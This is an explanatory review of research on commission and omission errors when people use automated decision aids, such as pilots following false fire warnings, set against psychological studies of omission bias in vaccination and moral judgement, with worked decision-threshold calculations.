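# Commission bias and omission bias in how people respond to automated decision aids

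## What do "omission" and "commission" mean when a machine gives advice?

An automated decision aid monitors a situation and warns or advises a person, who still makes the decision. Airliners, nuclear power plants and intensive care units have used such aids for decades, and newer ones mark suspicious areas on mammograms or help military officers identify targets. People who use these aids make a commission error when they follow bad advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem that the aid failed to report.

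Psychologists and economists use "omission bias" in a different sense, to mean the tendency to judge harm from action as worse than equal harm from inaction, or to prefer inaction when action has the better expected result. With an automated aid, people may instead be more reluctant to ignore a recommendation than to act on it, even when better evidence contradicts it. This reluctance can be called "commission bias". Researchers need to distinguish these terms before they can test whether commission bias exists and whether the machine contributes to it.

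### One cockpit, four responses

In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka presented a group of students with the following case. A pilot in a twin-engined airliner hears a bang, smells smoke and finds the aircraft hard to handle. The flight computer displays a message saying that engine 1 is on fire and that the pilot should turn it off. However, the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing.

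If the pilot does nothing, engine 1 keeps running. This is the default, the option that takes effect without any decision. Turning the engine off is the action. The computer may or may not have displayed a warning, and the pilot may or may not act, which gives four combinations for engine 1 alone.

| | The person acts | The person does not act |
|---|---|---|
| The aid warns or recommends action | Compliance. It is a commission error if the warning is false and other available evidence contradicts it. | Override. If the warning is true, the problem goes untreated, but this is not an omission error, because the aid did announce it. |
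| The aid is silent or reports that all is well | Override of an all-clear. If the aid is merely silent, the person has found the problem unaided. | Reliance. It is an omission error if there is a problem and the person fails to respond because the aid did not announce it. |

Compliance is doing what the aid recommends when it gives a warning, and reliance is taking no action when it gives none. The terms come from research on alarms. Meyer separated them as two forms of response to a warning system in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, and the experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already given some indication that they are two dimensions of trust. A person can show one without the other, as when a pilot might obey every alarm but still scan the gauges whenever the screen is blank.

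The bottom row includes a case that is hard to classify. In another of Skitka's scenarios, the gauges at a nuclear plant show the reactor core overheating, but the computer, when manually asked to check again, reports that all systems are fine. A supervisor who leaves the reactor running has relied on the computer despite knowing that the gauges contradict it. Skitka's definition of an omission error, failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it, does not fit this supervisor. Her definition of a commission error, following a directive despite contrary indications, fits better, although the outcome is a failure to act.

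Other papers define omission errors differently. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of experiments on how people deal with machines, defines an omission error as missing a critical event that the system did not flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) includes failures to act as well as failures to detect. The definition affects how many errors a study counts. Skitka's flight simulation study did not count pressing the wrong button as an omission error, because the participant had still noticed the event.

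Some definitions of commission errors leave out the condition about contradicting evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of cadets at the United States Military Academy, describes them as acting on incorrect or inappropriate guidance from the automation. Under that description, a pilot who obeys a false alarm with no working gauges commits the same error as one who has perfect gauges and disregards them, even though only the second pilot had a way to avoid it.

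The two errors are hard to compare. People can miss a red gauge whether or not a computer is also watching it, so an experimenter can remove the aid and see whether they miss it less often. Commission errors, as Skitka pointed out, have no equivalent in a group that works without an aid, because there is no wrong directive to follow. A high count of them alone therefore cannot show that the machine, rather than the advice, was responsible.

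### Errors and biases

A commission error is an outcome, and commission bias is a tendency that could produce it, but so could several other things. A pilot who follows an aid's wrong advice to shut down an engine may have done so without looking at the gauges. This is one form of automation bias, the use of an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. Or the pilot may have looked, but preferred to do something rather than nothing with smoke in the cockpit. That preference is action bias, and it would apply equally if a passenger had shouted the advice. The pilot may also have made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong.

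A person can also be biased without making errors. A pilot who cannot bring himself to ignore the computer will make no errors by following it as long as it is right.

"Automation bias" is a loose term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", and applies it to overlooked problems as well as to wrong advice. But a person who misses a problem the aid did not report usually has not discounted contradictory information, such as a gauge reading, because they never looked at it.

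Omission errors and omission bias differ even more. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives a typical example of the bias, in which a physician is unsure whether to give clot-dissolving treatment to a stroke patient with mild symptoms, and weighs a bleed caused by the treatment more heavily than the consequences of withholding it. The physician knowingly chooses between two options, whereas a participant who commits an omission error in a flight simulator generally doesn't know that there is anything to decide. Until people notice the problem, their preferences about harm by action and harm by inaction can't affect what they do.

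An experiment can measure omission bias and automation bias in the same people if it keeps them separate. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026), a study of how people repair faulty datasets, counted participants as showing omission bias when they systematically left missing values blank although a plausible value was available. It tested automation bias with a different task, in which participants made a decision, saw an automated recommendation and could then revise their answer towards it. Kahn and colleagues use both vocabularies. They define errors of omission as failures to act when the automation gave no alert, and later cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Both claims can be true, but neither supports the other. A recent framework for clinical AI, *MDEF-AI*, adds "AI Omission Trust", clinicians' tendency to take the absence of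 an alert as reassurance, which is close to reliance in Meyer's vocabulary.

Omission bias bears on the cockpit case through the top row of the table. A pilot who fears the harm he might do by shutting down a healthy engine more than the harm of letting a burning one run will tend to override the warning. Omission bias alone would lead pilots to comply too little with false alarms, so their frequent compliance needs another explanation.

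### What "commission bias" means elsewhere

Most readers who know the phrase "commission bias" will know it from medicine. Croskerry (2002) defined it as "the tendency toward action rather than inaction" in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, a catalogue of thirty biases and mental shortcuts for emergency physicians. He linked it to overconfidence and an urge to "do something", and he distinguished the tendency from the error, which occurs only when the doctor commits to a course of action inappropriately.

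Later medical writers have kept this sense. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of research on caesarean sections, uses "commission bias" for operating without medical need instead of waiting for an uncertain labour to progress, and contrasts it with omission bias. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, a paper on teaching doctors to prescribe, gives the example of a resident who treats a urinary infection as a more serious kidney infection for fear of missing one. A table from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) labels it "Commission (action) bias". None of these examples involves a machine. In medicine, commission bias means action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing, regardless of who or what suggests it.

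Researchers on automation rarely use the phrase "commission bias". Skitka wrote of "commission error biases" and tested "action bias" as a rival explanation for them. Chugunova and Sele, like Kahn and colleagues, write about errors of commission and treat them as a form of automation bias. "Commission bias" is a descriptive label for a reluctance to ignore automated recommendations, not an established term.

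The medical sense and the automation sense predict the same behaviour when an aid recommends action, as most alarms do. They predict different behaviour when the aid advises against action. In a scenario Skitka built, a driver is on a city highway late in the evening. The gauges show a hot engine and a problem with the oil pressure, but the on-board computer finds nothing wrong. A driver who prefers to act pulls over, while one who is reluctant to go against the computer keeps driving.

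Her cockpit case isolates the computer's influence in another way. The computer points to engine 1 and the gauges point to engine 2, which had to be failing so that both sources would call for a shutdown. A general preference for action cannot favour either engine, so any leaning towards engine 1 would have to come from the computer.

### The action threshold

None of this is yet enough to tell when a response is biased. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine has made a mistake in hindsight, but the pilot had to decide based on the probability that the engine was failing and how bad each possible mistake would be.

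Let p be the probability of a real problem, given everything the person knows. Let a be the cost of acting when there is no problem, and m the cost of not acting when there is one, each measured against the right choice in the same situation. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pm. Acting is cheaper when

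(1 − p)a < pm, which rearranges to p > a/(a + m).

The quantity a/(a + m) is the action threshold. If a needless shutdown is a loss of 1 and an unattended fire a loss of 4, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the pilot should act whenever the probability of fire is higher than that. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 from acting and 1.2 from waiting. A pilot who always acts at that probability makes the right choice each time, even though seven in ten of the shutdowns will be needless. If the losses are reversed, so that a needless shutdown is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.8.

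The aid's message affects the decision by changing p. Suppose the chance of a fire was 5% before the message, and the computer gives a warning in 90% of real fires and in 10% of cases without one. By Bayes' rule, the warning alone raises p to about 0.32, which is above the threshold of 0.2. Suppose the pilot also checks the gauges, whose mistakes are independent of the computer's. If they read normal for 90% of healthy engines and only 10% of burning ones, a normal reading brings p back down to 0.05, and the pilot should override the warning. If they still read normal for 90% of healthy engines but also for 60% of burning ones, p is 0.24, and the pilot should comply. In roughly three out of four such cases the engine will turn out to be healthy, and an observer who applies the usual definition will record a commission error because the pilot followed a wrong recommendation that other evidence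 contradicted, even though complying was the right decision.

The threshold also gives commission bias a more exact meaning. A warning is evidence, so it can properly raise p, but it should not lower the threshold unless it changes the costs. A pilot who would act at 0.2 on his own reading of the instruments, but at 0.1 once the computer recommends acting, is treating the recommendation as more than evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) analyse decision-makers of roughly this type, whose preferences depend on the recommendation itself. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a related shift in an online experiment with 290 people. When the design gave a recommendation, participants required less evidence and made a different mix of errors, but their overall performance stayed the same.

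The lack of such a standard has caused problems in research on AI advice. A common definition of "appropriate reliance" is accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition confuses a person's beliefs about the AI's accuracy with the choice the person makes based on those beliefs. Their own definition of "reliance", which also covers compliance, is the probability that a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. A person over-relies if this probability is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information and payoffs, and under-relies if it is lower. A person who follows the AI exactly as often as the rational decision-maker can still decide badly by following it on the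 wrong occasions, and Guo and colleagues measure that loss separately.

Skitka's flight simulations avoided most of these difficulties by design. She told participants that the automated aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate. If a perfectly accurate gauge reads normal, p is zero, which is below the action threshold no matter how bad each of the two mistakes would be. A participant who had read the gauge and believed the instructions had no reason to follow the aid. Real gauges also fail, so an observer has to know how often they fail and how bad each mistake would have been before calling a real pilot biased.

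## What is the omission bias found in psychology and economics?

In the best-known test of omission bias, Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked students to imagine a flu that kills 10 out of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine prevents the flu completely, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily those the flu would have killed. The students had to state the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate a one-year-old of their own.

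The flu kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and the vaccine removes that risk but can itself be fatal. A parent who wants the child to live should therefore accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. A parent who refuses at 6 is choosing the larger risk of death, apparently because the smaller one would come from something the parent did. On average, the students were willing to accept a rate of up to about 5.5.

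A student who stops at 5 is in effect counting one death from the vaccine as heavily as two from the flu. The same weighting would change the pilot's decision in the cockpit case. His action threshold was 0.2, and the probability of fire given the warning alone was about 0.32, so he should have shut the engine down. If he gives double weight to harm he causes by acting, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33, and he leaves the engine running.

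People vary widely around the average. In another of Ritov and Baron's experiments, 53 students chose the highest vaccine risk that the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Of these, 23% would tolerate none, 9% gave the highest answers, 9 or 10, and 57% fell in between. Raising the price of the vaccine from $2 to $10 per child made almost no difference, so expense does not explain the reluctance. Answers changed much more when Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway, and the share who accepted the highest risk rose from 9% to 47%.

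The students also minded deaths less when the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to protect children. The average acceptable death rate for that vaccine was about 7. It was only about 4.4 for a vaccine whose deaths would all fall within a group of susceptible children whom no available test could identify, although the overall risk was the same as before. A susceptible group for the flu had no significant effect. Missing information put people off acting only when it concerned the results of acting.

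### Judging other people

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, looked for the same asymmetry in moral judgement. In one story, John knows that his opponent in the next day's tennis final, the professional Ivan Lendl, is allergic to cayenne pepper. At dinner, John either recommends the house salad dressing, which contains cayenne, or says nothing while Lendl orders it himself. In both versions, John wants Lendl to get a stomach ache, and Lendl gets one. Of 57 students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated a silent version as worse. Similarly, 68% made the same distinction about a witness who either lies to the police about a car accident or withholds the truth.

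People who act usually intend the harm more than people who stand by, and the students might have assumed this about John. Spranca and colleagues therefore gave 36 people a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of these, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same either way, yet 10 of the 33 still thought the recommendation was worse, and none thought the silence was worse. The bias thus appeared in under a third of people, down from two thirds. Some of the drop may have come from other changes, since this version also left out the outcome and asked for the judgement differently.

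Even fewer people were willing to choose a worse option to avoid acting. Spranca and colleagues gave people a set of medical decisions in which an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this damage had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. People rated doing nothing above the safer treatment in 13% of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, people rated the riskier treatment above doing nothing in 2% of comparisons.

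### Causation, regret and loss

Of the 26 people who showed the bias and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John played a larger causal role when he recommended the dressing than when he said nothing, and that this justified judging him more harshly. A harmful omission normally has another obvious cause, in this case Lendl's own order, and the harm would have happened even if John had stayed at home.

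Spranca and colleagues isolated this last feature with a story about a soldier who avoids a difficult mission by missing a radio message. In one version, the soldier notices that the antenna points the wrong way and leaves it. In the other, the soldier is blocking the antenna by standing next to it and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but in the second version the message would have arrived if the soldier had not been there. About half of the 27 people asked thought the second was worse.

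Spranca and colleagues consider this reasoning a mistake, because John was not at home and his decision should be compared with what would have happened if he had taken his other option. Some philosophers, among them Frances Kamm, defend a moral difference between killing and letting die, so whether the pattern in moral judgement is a bias depends partly on whether they are right. That defence applies less well to the vaccine problem when a parent is choosing for one child, because the same child bears both risks and has a better chance with the vaccine.

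Another explanation for omission bias is based on regret. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *The psychology of preferences*, described two investors who both end up with shares in company A and would have been $1,200 better off with company B. Paul already owned shares in A and decided not to switch to B, while George owned shares in B and switched to A. Most people expect George to feel worse.

Kahneman and Miller explained this in *Norm theory* (1986). People judge an outcome by comparing it with alternatives they can easily imagine, and it is easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't. Inaction therefore becomes the usual reference point. George compares his result with what he would have had if he had left his shares alone, while Paul tends to see his as the way things turned out. People who expect to feel as George does have a reason not to act.

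If inaction is the reference point, acting should also make good results feel better. Baron and Ritov (1994) tested this in *Reference points and omission bias* by asking 62 students to compare two investors who got the same result, one after switching shares and the other after doing nothing. When the result was the worse of two possible results, 68% thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better. Only 39% thought so when it was the better one, and a majority thought the investor who had switched would feel better, though that majority was not statistically significant.

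Norm theory alone would make action both more attractive and more frightening. It predicts a general preference for inaction only if people also give bad results more weight than good ones, a tendency known as loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If people count vaccine deaths as losses and prevented flu deaths as gains, they would accept a vaccine risk of up to 10/2.25, or about 4.4 in 10,000, which is not far from the average answer. But that ratio would not explain why nearly a quarter of the students in the government version refused all risk.

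Regret and moral judgement may also have different sources. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a later replication of the bias in moral judgement, links stronger perceived causation and intent to harsher judgements but less perceived regret. Less regret makes sense for someone like John, who wanted the harm. The finding also means that an explanation of how people judge John may not explain how they choose for their own child.

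### Inaction and the status quo

Paul did nothing, but he also kept what he had. People may be attached to the status quo, the existing state of affairs, and care little about whether they act. In most everyday choices, inaction and the status quo go together, because keeping things as they are requires no action.

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated them by adding two investors. Frank owns shares in company B, and his investment manager asks whether he would object to a switch to company A. He doesn't object, and the switch goes ahead. Henry owns shares in A, and his manager asks whether he would object to a switch to B. He objects and keeps his shares. All four investors end up with A and would have been $1,200 better off with B. Twenty students ranked them from 1 for the one who feels worst to 4 for the one who feels least bad, with these averages:

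| | Did nothing | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same shares | Paul: 3.35 | Henry: 1.40 |
| Ended up with different shares | Frank: 2.20 | George: 2.05 |

The students ranked Henry last, although he should feel better than Frank if change were what people regretted. Across five stories of this kind, 14 of the 20 students usually expected the person in Henry's position to feel worse than the person in Frank's, and 4 usually expected the reverse.

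Ritov and Baron found the same thing in choices. Fifty students chose between pairs of options, such as two insurance policies or two student loans. The experimenters independently varied which option was already in force and which one required a deliberate objection or change. Students favored inaction 72% of the time when their choice depended on which option required action, but they favored the status quo only 51% of the time when their choice depended on which option was already in force, which is no better than chance.

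In later experiments, Baron and Ritov (1994) did find some attachment to the status quo, and they cite work by Schweitzer that found it even when neither option was an omission. People therefore seem to have both omission bias and status quo bias, and studies that do not separate the two will overstate whichever one they measure.

Henry also goes against his manager's proposal, so part of his expected regret may come from having rejected a suggestion. A machine's recommendation might shift the reference point in the same way. This effect can't fully explain omission bias, since Ritov and Baron's students favoured inaction about as strongly when no option was already in force and nobody had proposed a change.

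### Selfishness by doing nothing

Gärtner and Sandberg (2017), in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, tested omission bias with real money and tried to remove everything else that normally comes with inaction, including suggested options and saved effort. In their first experiment, 400 participants in Copenhagen divided money with an anonymous stranger. They could take 90 kroner and leave the stranger 10, or give both people 70. The computer had already ticked one of the two boxes. Half the participants had to press a button to confirm the ticked option, and the other half could accept it by letting a 40-second timer run out. Everyone had to wait for the timer, so doing nothing saved a click but no time.

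When the selfish division was already ticked, 43.8% of participants who had to confirm it chose it, compared with 46.7% of those who could let it take effect by doing nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but the first choice alone could not rule out an effect as large as 17 percentage points. Pooling the choices with a selfish suggestion from all 14 rounds gave an estimated difference of 0.4 percentage points and ruled out a difference much larger than 6 points.

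The ticked box itself had hardly any influence in that experiment, so Gärtner and Sandberg ran a second one online with a stronger suggestion. They told 302 of the 453 participants that they would receive $1.05 and the other person $0.05, then offered the alternative of $0.70 each. The rest saw the same two options without a suggestion.

Without a suggestion, 33.8% chose the selfish division. With the suggestion, 57.6% chose it when they had to confirm it and 56.3% when they could also get it by doing nothing. In a third experiment with a 20-second timer, the corresponding figures were 35.6%, 45.6% and 48.0%, but the effect of the suggestion was weaker and fell just short of significance. Most participants who chose the selfish division when they could have got it by doing nothing clicked anyway. The suggestion made people more selfish, but being able to accept it passively had no detectable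 further effect.

Field evidence shows that people often stay with the default pension plan or organ donation status, but omission bias is only one possible explanation. A default is usually also a suggestion, keeping it saves effort, and some people don't know they have a choice.

Dutch health insurance is a typical case. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* (van Winssen, van Kleef and van de Ven, 2015) reports that 11% of insured people in 2014 agreed to pay more of their own medical costs in return for a lower premium, while about 48% would have gained from the largest such arrangement. The paper lists omission bias as one of six possible reasons for the low uptake, along with loss aversion, dislike of unknown probabilities and lack of ready money. The gap between 11% and 48% doesn't show which of these reasons were responsible, and it includes people who could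 not have been sure in advance that they would stay healthy.

Gärtner and Sandberg's result is limited because their participants could lose only money, and Gärtner found in a separate study that omission effects were weaker for loss of property than for physical harm. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, propose that people choose harmful omissions because others condemn them less. In their money game, participants took a selfish passive option more often when a third party could punish them. Gärtner and Sandberg's participants had anonymous partners and faced no punishment, so they had little to gain from being selfish by omission.

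### How firm is the bias?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, disputed both that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate and that such reluctance would be a bias. They gave 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults a decision in which the risks from the disease and the vaccine were balanced. With balanced risks, even a slight preference for inaction should lead people to refuse the vaccine, yet a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb argued that the questions in earlier studies had made it falsely appear that most people opposed vaccination.

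Ritov and Baron's 1990 data partly support this complaint. In one experiment, they reversed the question and asked each student how many children would have to die from the flu before the student would vaccinate. For a vaccine that kills 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584, about 258 times as many as the vaccine kills. For a vaccine that kills 1,000 in 100,000, it was 10,693, about 11 times as many. In the original format, the average answer implied a ratio of less than 2. A few very large answers can inflate an average. It is also hard to apply a preference to a real decision when its measured strength varies this much with the question.

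Connolly and Reb also found that people's intentions depended on which outcome they expected to regret. Some expected to regret vaccinating and others expected to regret not vaccinating. Few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices.

Baron and Ritov (2004) replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* with new data, collected using methods they considered appropriate, that again showed the bias. They also changed the claim in two ways. They found that the bias depended largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acts. They also found that people differed widely, with some preferring action, and argued that the bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority has it. For example, a minority refusing vaccination can be enough to let a disease spread.

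There is some evidence that omission bias affects real decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and found that omission bias was associated with resistance to vaccination. Those readers were not typical parents, and someone who already distrusts a vaccine may answer a hypothetical question in line with that distrust. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, cite further studies with the same result, including one that measured the bias before the parents made their decisions, which weakens the second objection.

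Jiménez and colleagues asked 202 women to imagine a child with a list of symptoms, caused either by a vaccine or by the disease it would have prevented. The women rated the symptoms as equally severe in both cases and remembered them equally well. In an earlier study by Connolly and Reb, 60% of participants rated the two kinds of harm as equally serious and only 8% rated the side effects as worse. People do not seem to think that symptoms are worse when a vaccine causes them, so if they are biased, the bias concerns the decision and who is responsible for it.

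*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect was g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where g is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People therefore judged harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions, or avoided them more, by a little under half a standard deviation. This is a moderate effect, but the interval runs from very small to large. Some tests suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, though the effect remained after most corrections for this.

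The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. The individual experiments fit this pattern. Two thirds of people excused John's silence, but few chose the worse medical option, and Gärtner and Sandberg found no effect. Omission bias is better established in how people judge others than in how they act.

### When people prefer to act

As early as 1990, Ritov and Baron noted that the bias can reverse when the decision-maker is responsible for others. Pilots and doctors normally have this responsibility, which is a reason not to apply results from students in hypothetical scenarios directly to them.

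Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) systematically examined the reverse tendency in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*. They argue that people like to act, often for good reasons, and that this preference becomes a bias when they extend it to situations where those reasons don't apply. In their surveys about hypothetical environmental decisions, respondents liked to produce gains through their own choices.

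*Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks from top competitions, where the goalkeepers are professionals and the stakes are high. The goalkeepers jumped to one side in 94% of the kicks. They saved about 13% or 14% of kicks when they jumped and 33% when they stayed in the centre. Bar-Eli and colleagues explain the jumping with norm theory. Because goalkeepers normally jump, they expect to feel worse about letting in a goal after standing still than after jumping the wrong way.

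The 33% comes from only 18 kicks, six of which the goalkeeper saved. If goalkeepers stood still more often, kickers would aim at the centre less often, so the advantage would shrink. The figures suggest that goalkeepers jump too often, but they don't show by how much.

In *The inaction effect in the psychology of regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) showed experimentally that people sometimes expect inaction to cause more regret than action. In one of their stories, two football coaches have each lost a match. One changes the team for the next match, the other does not, and both lose again. Participants expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret. When the earlier result was good, or the story mentioned no earlier result, they expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret, as in the older studies.

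Norm theory can explain both patterns if the reference point is whatever people regard as normal in the situation, which is often but not always inaction. This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any preference fits it if researchers decide afterwards what was normal. Zeelenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the earlier result themselves and predicting the reversal. However, they measured the regret people expect others to feel, not whether a coach who has just lost will actually change a team he should leave alone.

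## How often do people obey wrong instructions and miss unannounced problems?

The first figures came from a flight simulator in which crews had to decide which engine to shut down. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared crews who used a paper checklist with crews who used one of two electronic systems. With paper, the crew has to check the instruments for an engine's state, whereas a checklist with automatic sensing displays that state, so the crew can work through the steps without looking anywhere else.

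Skitka later modelled her cockpit case on this simulation, in which the automated indications and the traditional instruments also pointed to different engines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist followed its wrong advice, and 25% of those with the paper checklist made the same mistake.

A quarter of the pilots using a paper checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 75% of those using the automated checklist. The automated checklist can therefore account for only the difference of 50 percentage points. Simulations with full crews tend to be small, so the exact size of that difference is uncertain.

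Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who carried out the steps from memory with crews who read them from the checklist. They concluded that both memory and automated checklists discourage people from gathering information. Part of the danger may therefore come from any procedure that lets people act without looking at the engine, since a crew working from memory is not deferring to a machine.

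### Pilots and a false fire warning

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Mark Burdick of NASA published a study of pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The simulated flights included problems that the automation did not announce and a false warning of an engine fire.

The pilots made both commission and omission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones. They may have learned to check the other instruments less often after years of flying with automation that nearly always works.

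Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine when a false fire alert appeared. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

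The pilots therefore broke their own rule, even though the evidence strongly favored waiting. In the earlier example, the warning raised the probability of a fire to 32%, and one normal gauge reading brought it back down to 5%. Five such readings would bring it below one in 100,000 if the indicators err independently. At that probability, shutting down the engine would make sense only if ignoring a real fire were more than 100,000 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine. Real indicators can share a fault, which would weaken the evidence, but a pilot who had looked at all five would still have had strong grounds to wait.

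Many pilots may have believed that they had checked for other signs of fire. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. A pilot who remembers other signs of fire can shut down the engine and still sincerely believe that an alert alone is not enough reason to do so. The false memories may have formed during the flight, or later, when the pilots had to explain themselves. Either way, researchers cannot find out what evidence people used just by asking them.

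The experimenters also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Regardless of group, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so the feeling itself may not have prevented any errors.

The false fire alert shows how readily trained pilots comply, but not why. All of them were responding to an automated alert, so we can't tell whether they would have reacted differently to a colleague shouting "fire". They were also in a simulator, where a needless shutdown endangers nobody.

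### One hundred events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's next experiment, published in 1999 and described in detail in Skitka's NASA report, included a group that did the same work without an aid. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to watch a map and a set of gauges while using a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft lined up with a moving circle, which took constant attention. When the aircraft passed a coloured triangle on the map, they had to press the matching button. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. If they did nothing, the gauges returned to normal after ten seconds. There were 100 events in total, about one every 40 seconds.

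Half of the students had an aid that announced events in a corner of the screen and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events, two of each kind, and it gave six instructions that the map or gauges contradicted. The students knew that only the aid could be wrong.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Of the 39 students whose commission errors Skitka reports, nine obeyed all six wrong directives and nine obeyed five, but ten obeyed two or fewer, including one who obeyed none.

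The aid nevertheless improved performance overall:

| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid worked properly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| The aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| The aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.01 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided group's 6.01 is its total minus the two rows above. Apart from rounding, it is a perfect score, because these students had no directives to obey.

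The aid gave the students about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed. At these rates, with failures split evenly between silence and wrong directives, the net benefit would disappear if the aid failed in about one event in five, instead of the study's one in eight or so. This calculation assumes students would not have become more careful with a worse aid. It also counts every mistake equally, although in a real cockpit one missed warning could matter more than many unnecessary button presses.

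The overall improvement fits the wider evidence. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) observe that most research finds better performance with computerised decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

The aid did not free up attention for anything else that Skitka measured. Students who had it did no better at the joystick task than students who didn't, and they rated the experiment as equally difficult and their own effort as equally high.

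Skitka's discussion in the NASA report wrongly gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%. They missed an average of 2.44 events, so their accuracy was 59%, and only 59% is consistent with her total of 88.67. Aviation Today's summary of the published article gives error rates of 65% for wrong directives and 41% for unannounced events, compared with 3% for unannounced events without an aid. These percentages match the averages in the NASA report, so the 65% given as accuracy was probably the commission error rate.

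The 3% slightly understates the unaided students' errors, because Skitka's scoring excused wrong button presses on the six unannounced events. On the 88 ordinary events, these students gave the correct response only 82% of the time. The lenient scoring doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, because she applied it to both.

### What the students thought of the aid

The students underrated the aid when they estimated its accuracy at the end. It was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving directives, but their average estimates were 81% and 82%. They may have trusted it more at the start, before they saw some of its failures, so these estimates don't rule out the possibility that they made errors because they overrated the aid.

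A low estimate of the aid's accuracy also need not stop someone from obeying it. A student who thinks four out of five directives are correct, and who doesn't want to look away from the joystick task, will usually do the right thing by following them. The mistake is failing to check a gauge that would show whether the directive is correct.

Skitka also correlated the students' errors with their answers to the questionnaire. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate obeyed more of its wrong directives (0.59), as did students who said it let them offload responsibility for the map and gauges (0.66). Students with either belief also missed more events, but these correlations were weaker (0.44 each).

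She then writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her correlation table shows the opposite. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid issued wrong directives obeyed fewer such directives (−0.44) and missed fewer unannounced events (−0.35). The confusion probably arose because the questionnaire measured reliability by asking how often the aid failed, so a high answer meant low reliability.

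Even with the sign corrected, the correlation doesn't show that distrust protects people. Students who often looked at the gauges would have avoided more errors and also caught more of the aid's mistakes. Checking could therefore have lowered their opinion of the aid.

### Is wrong advice worse than silence?

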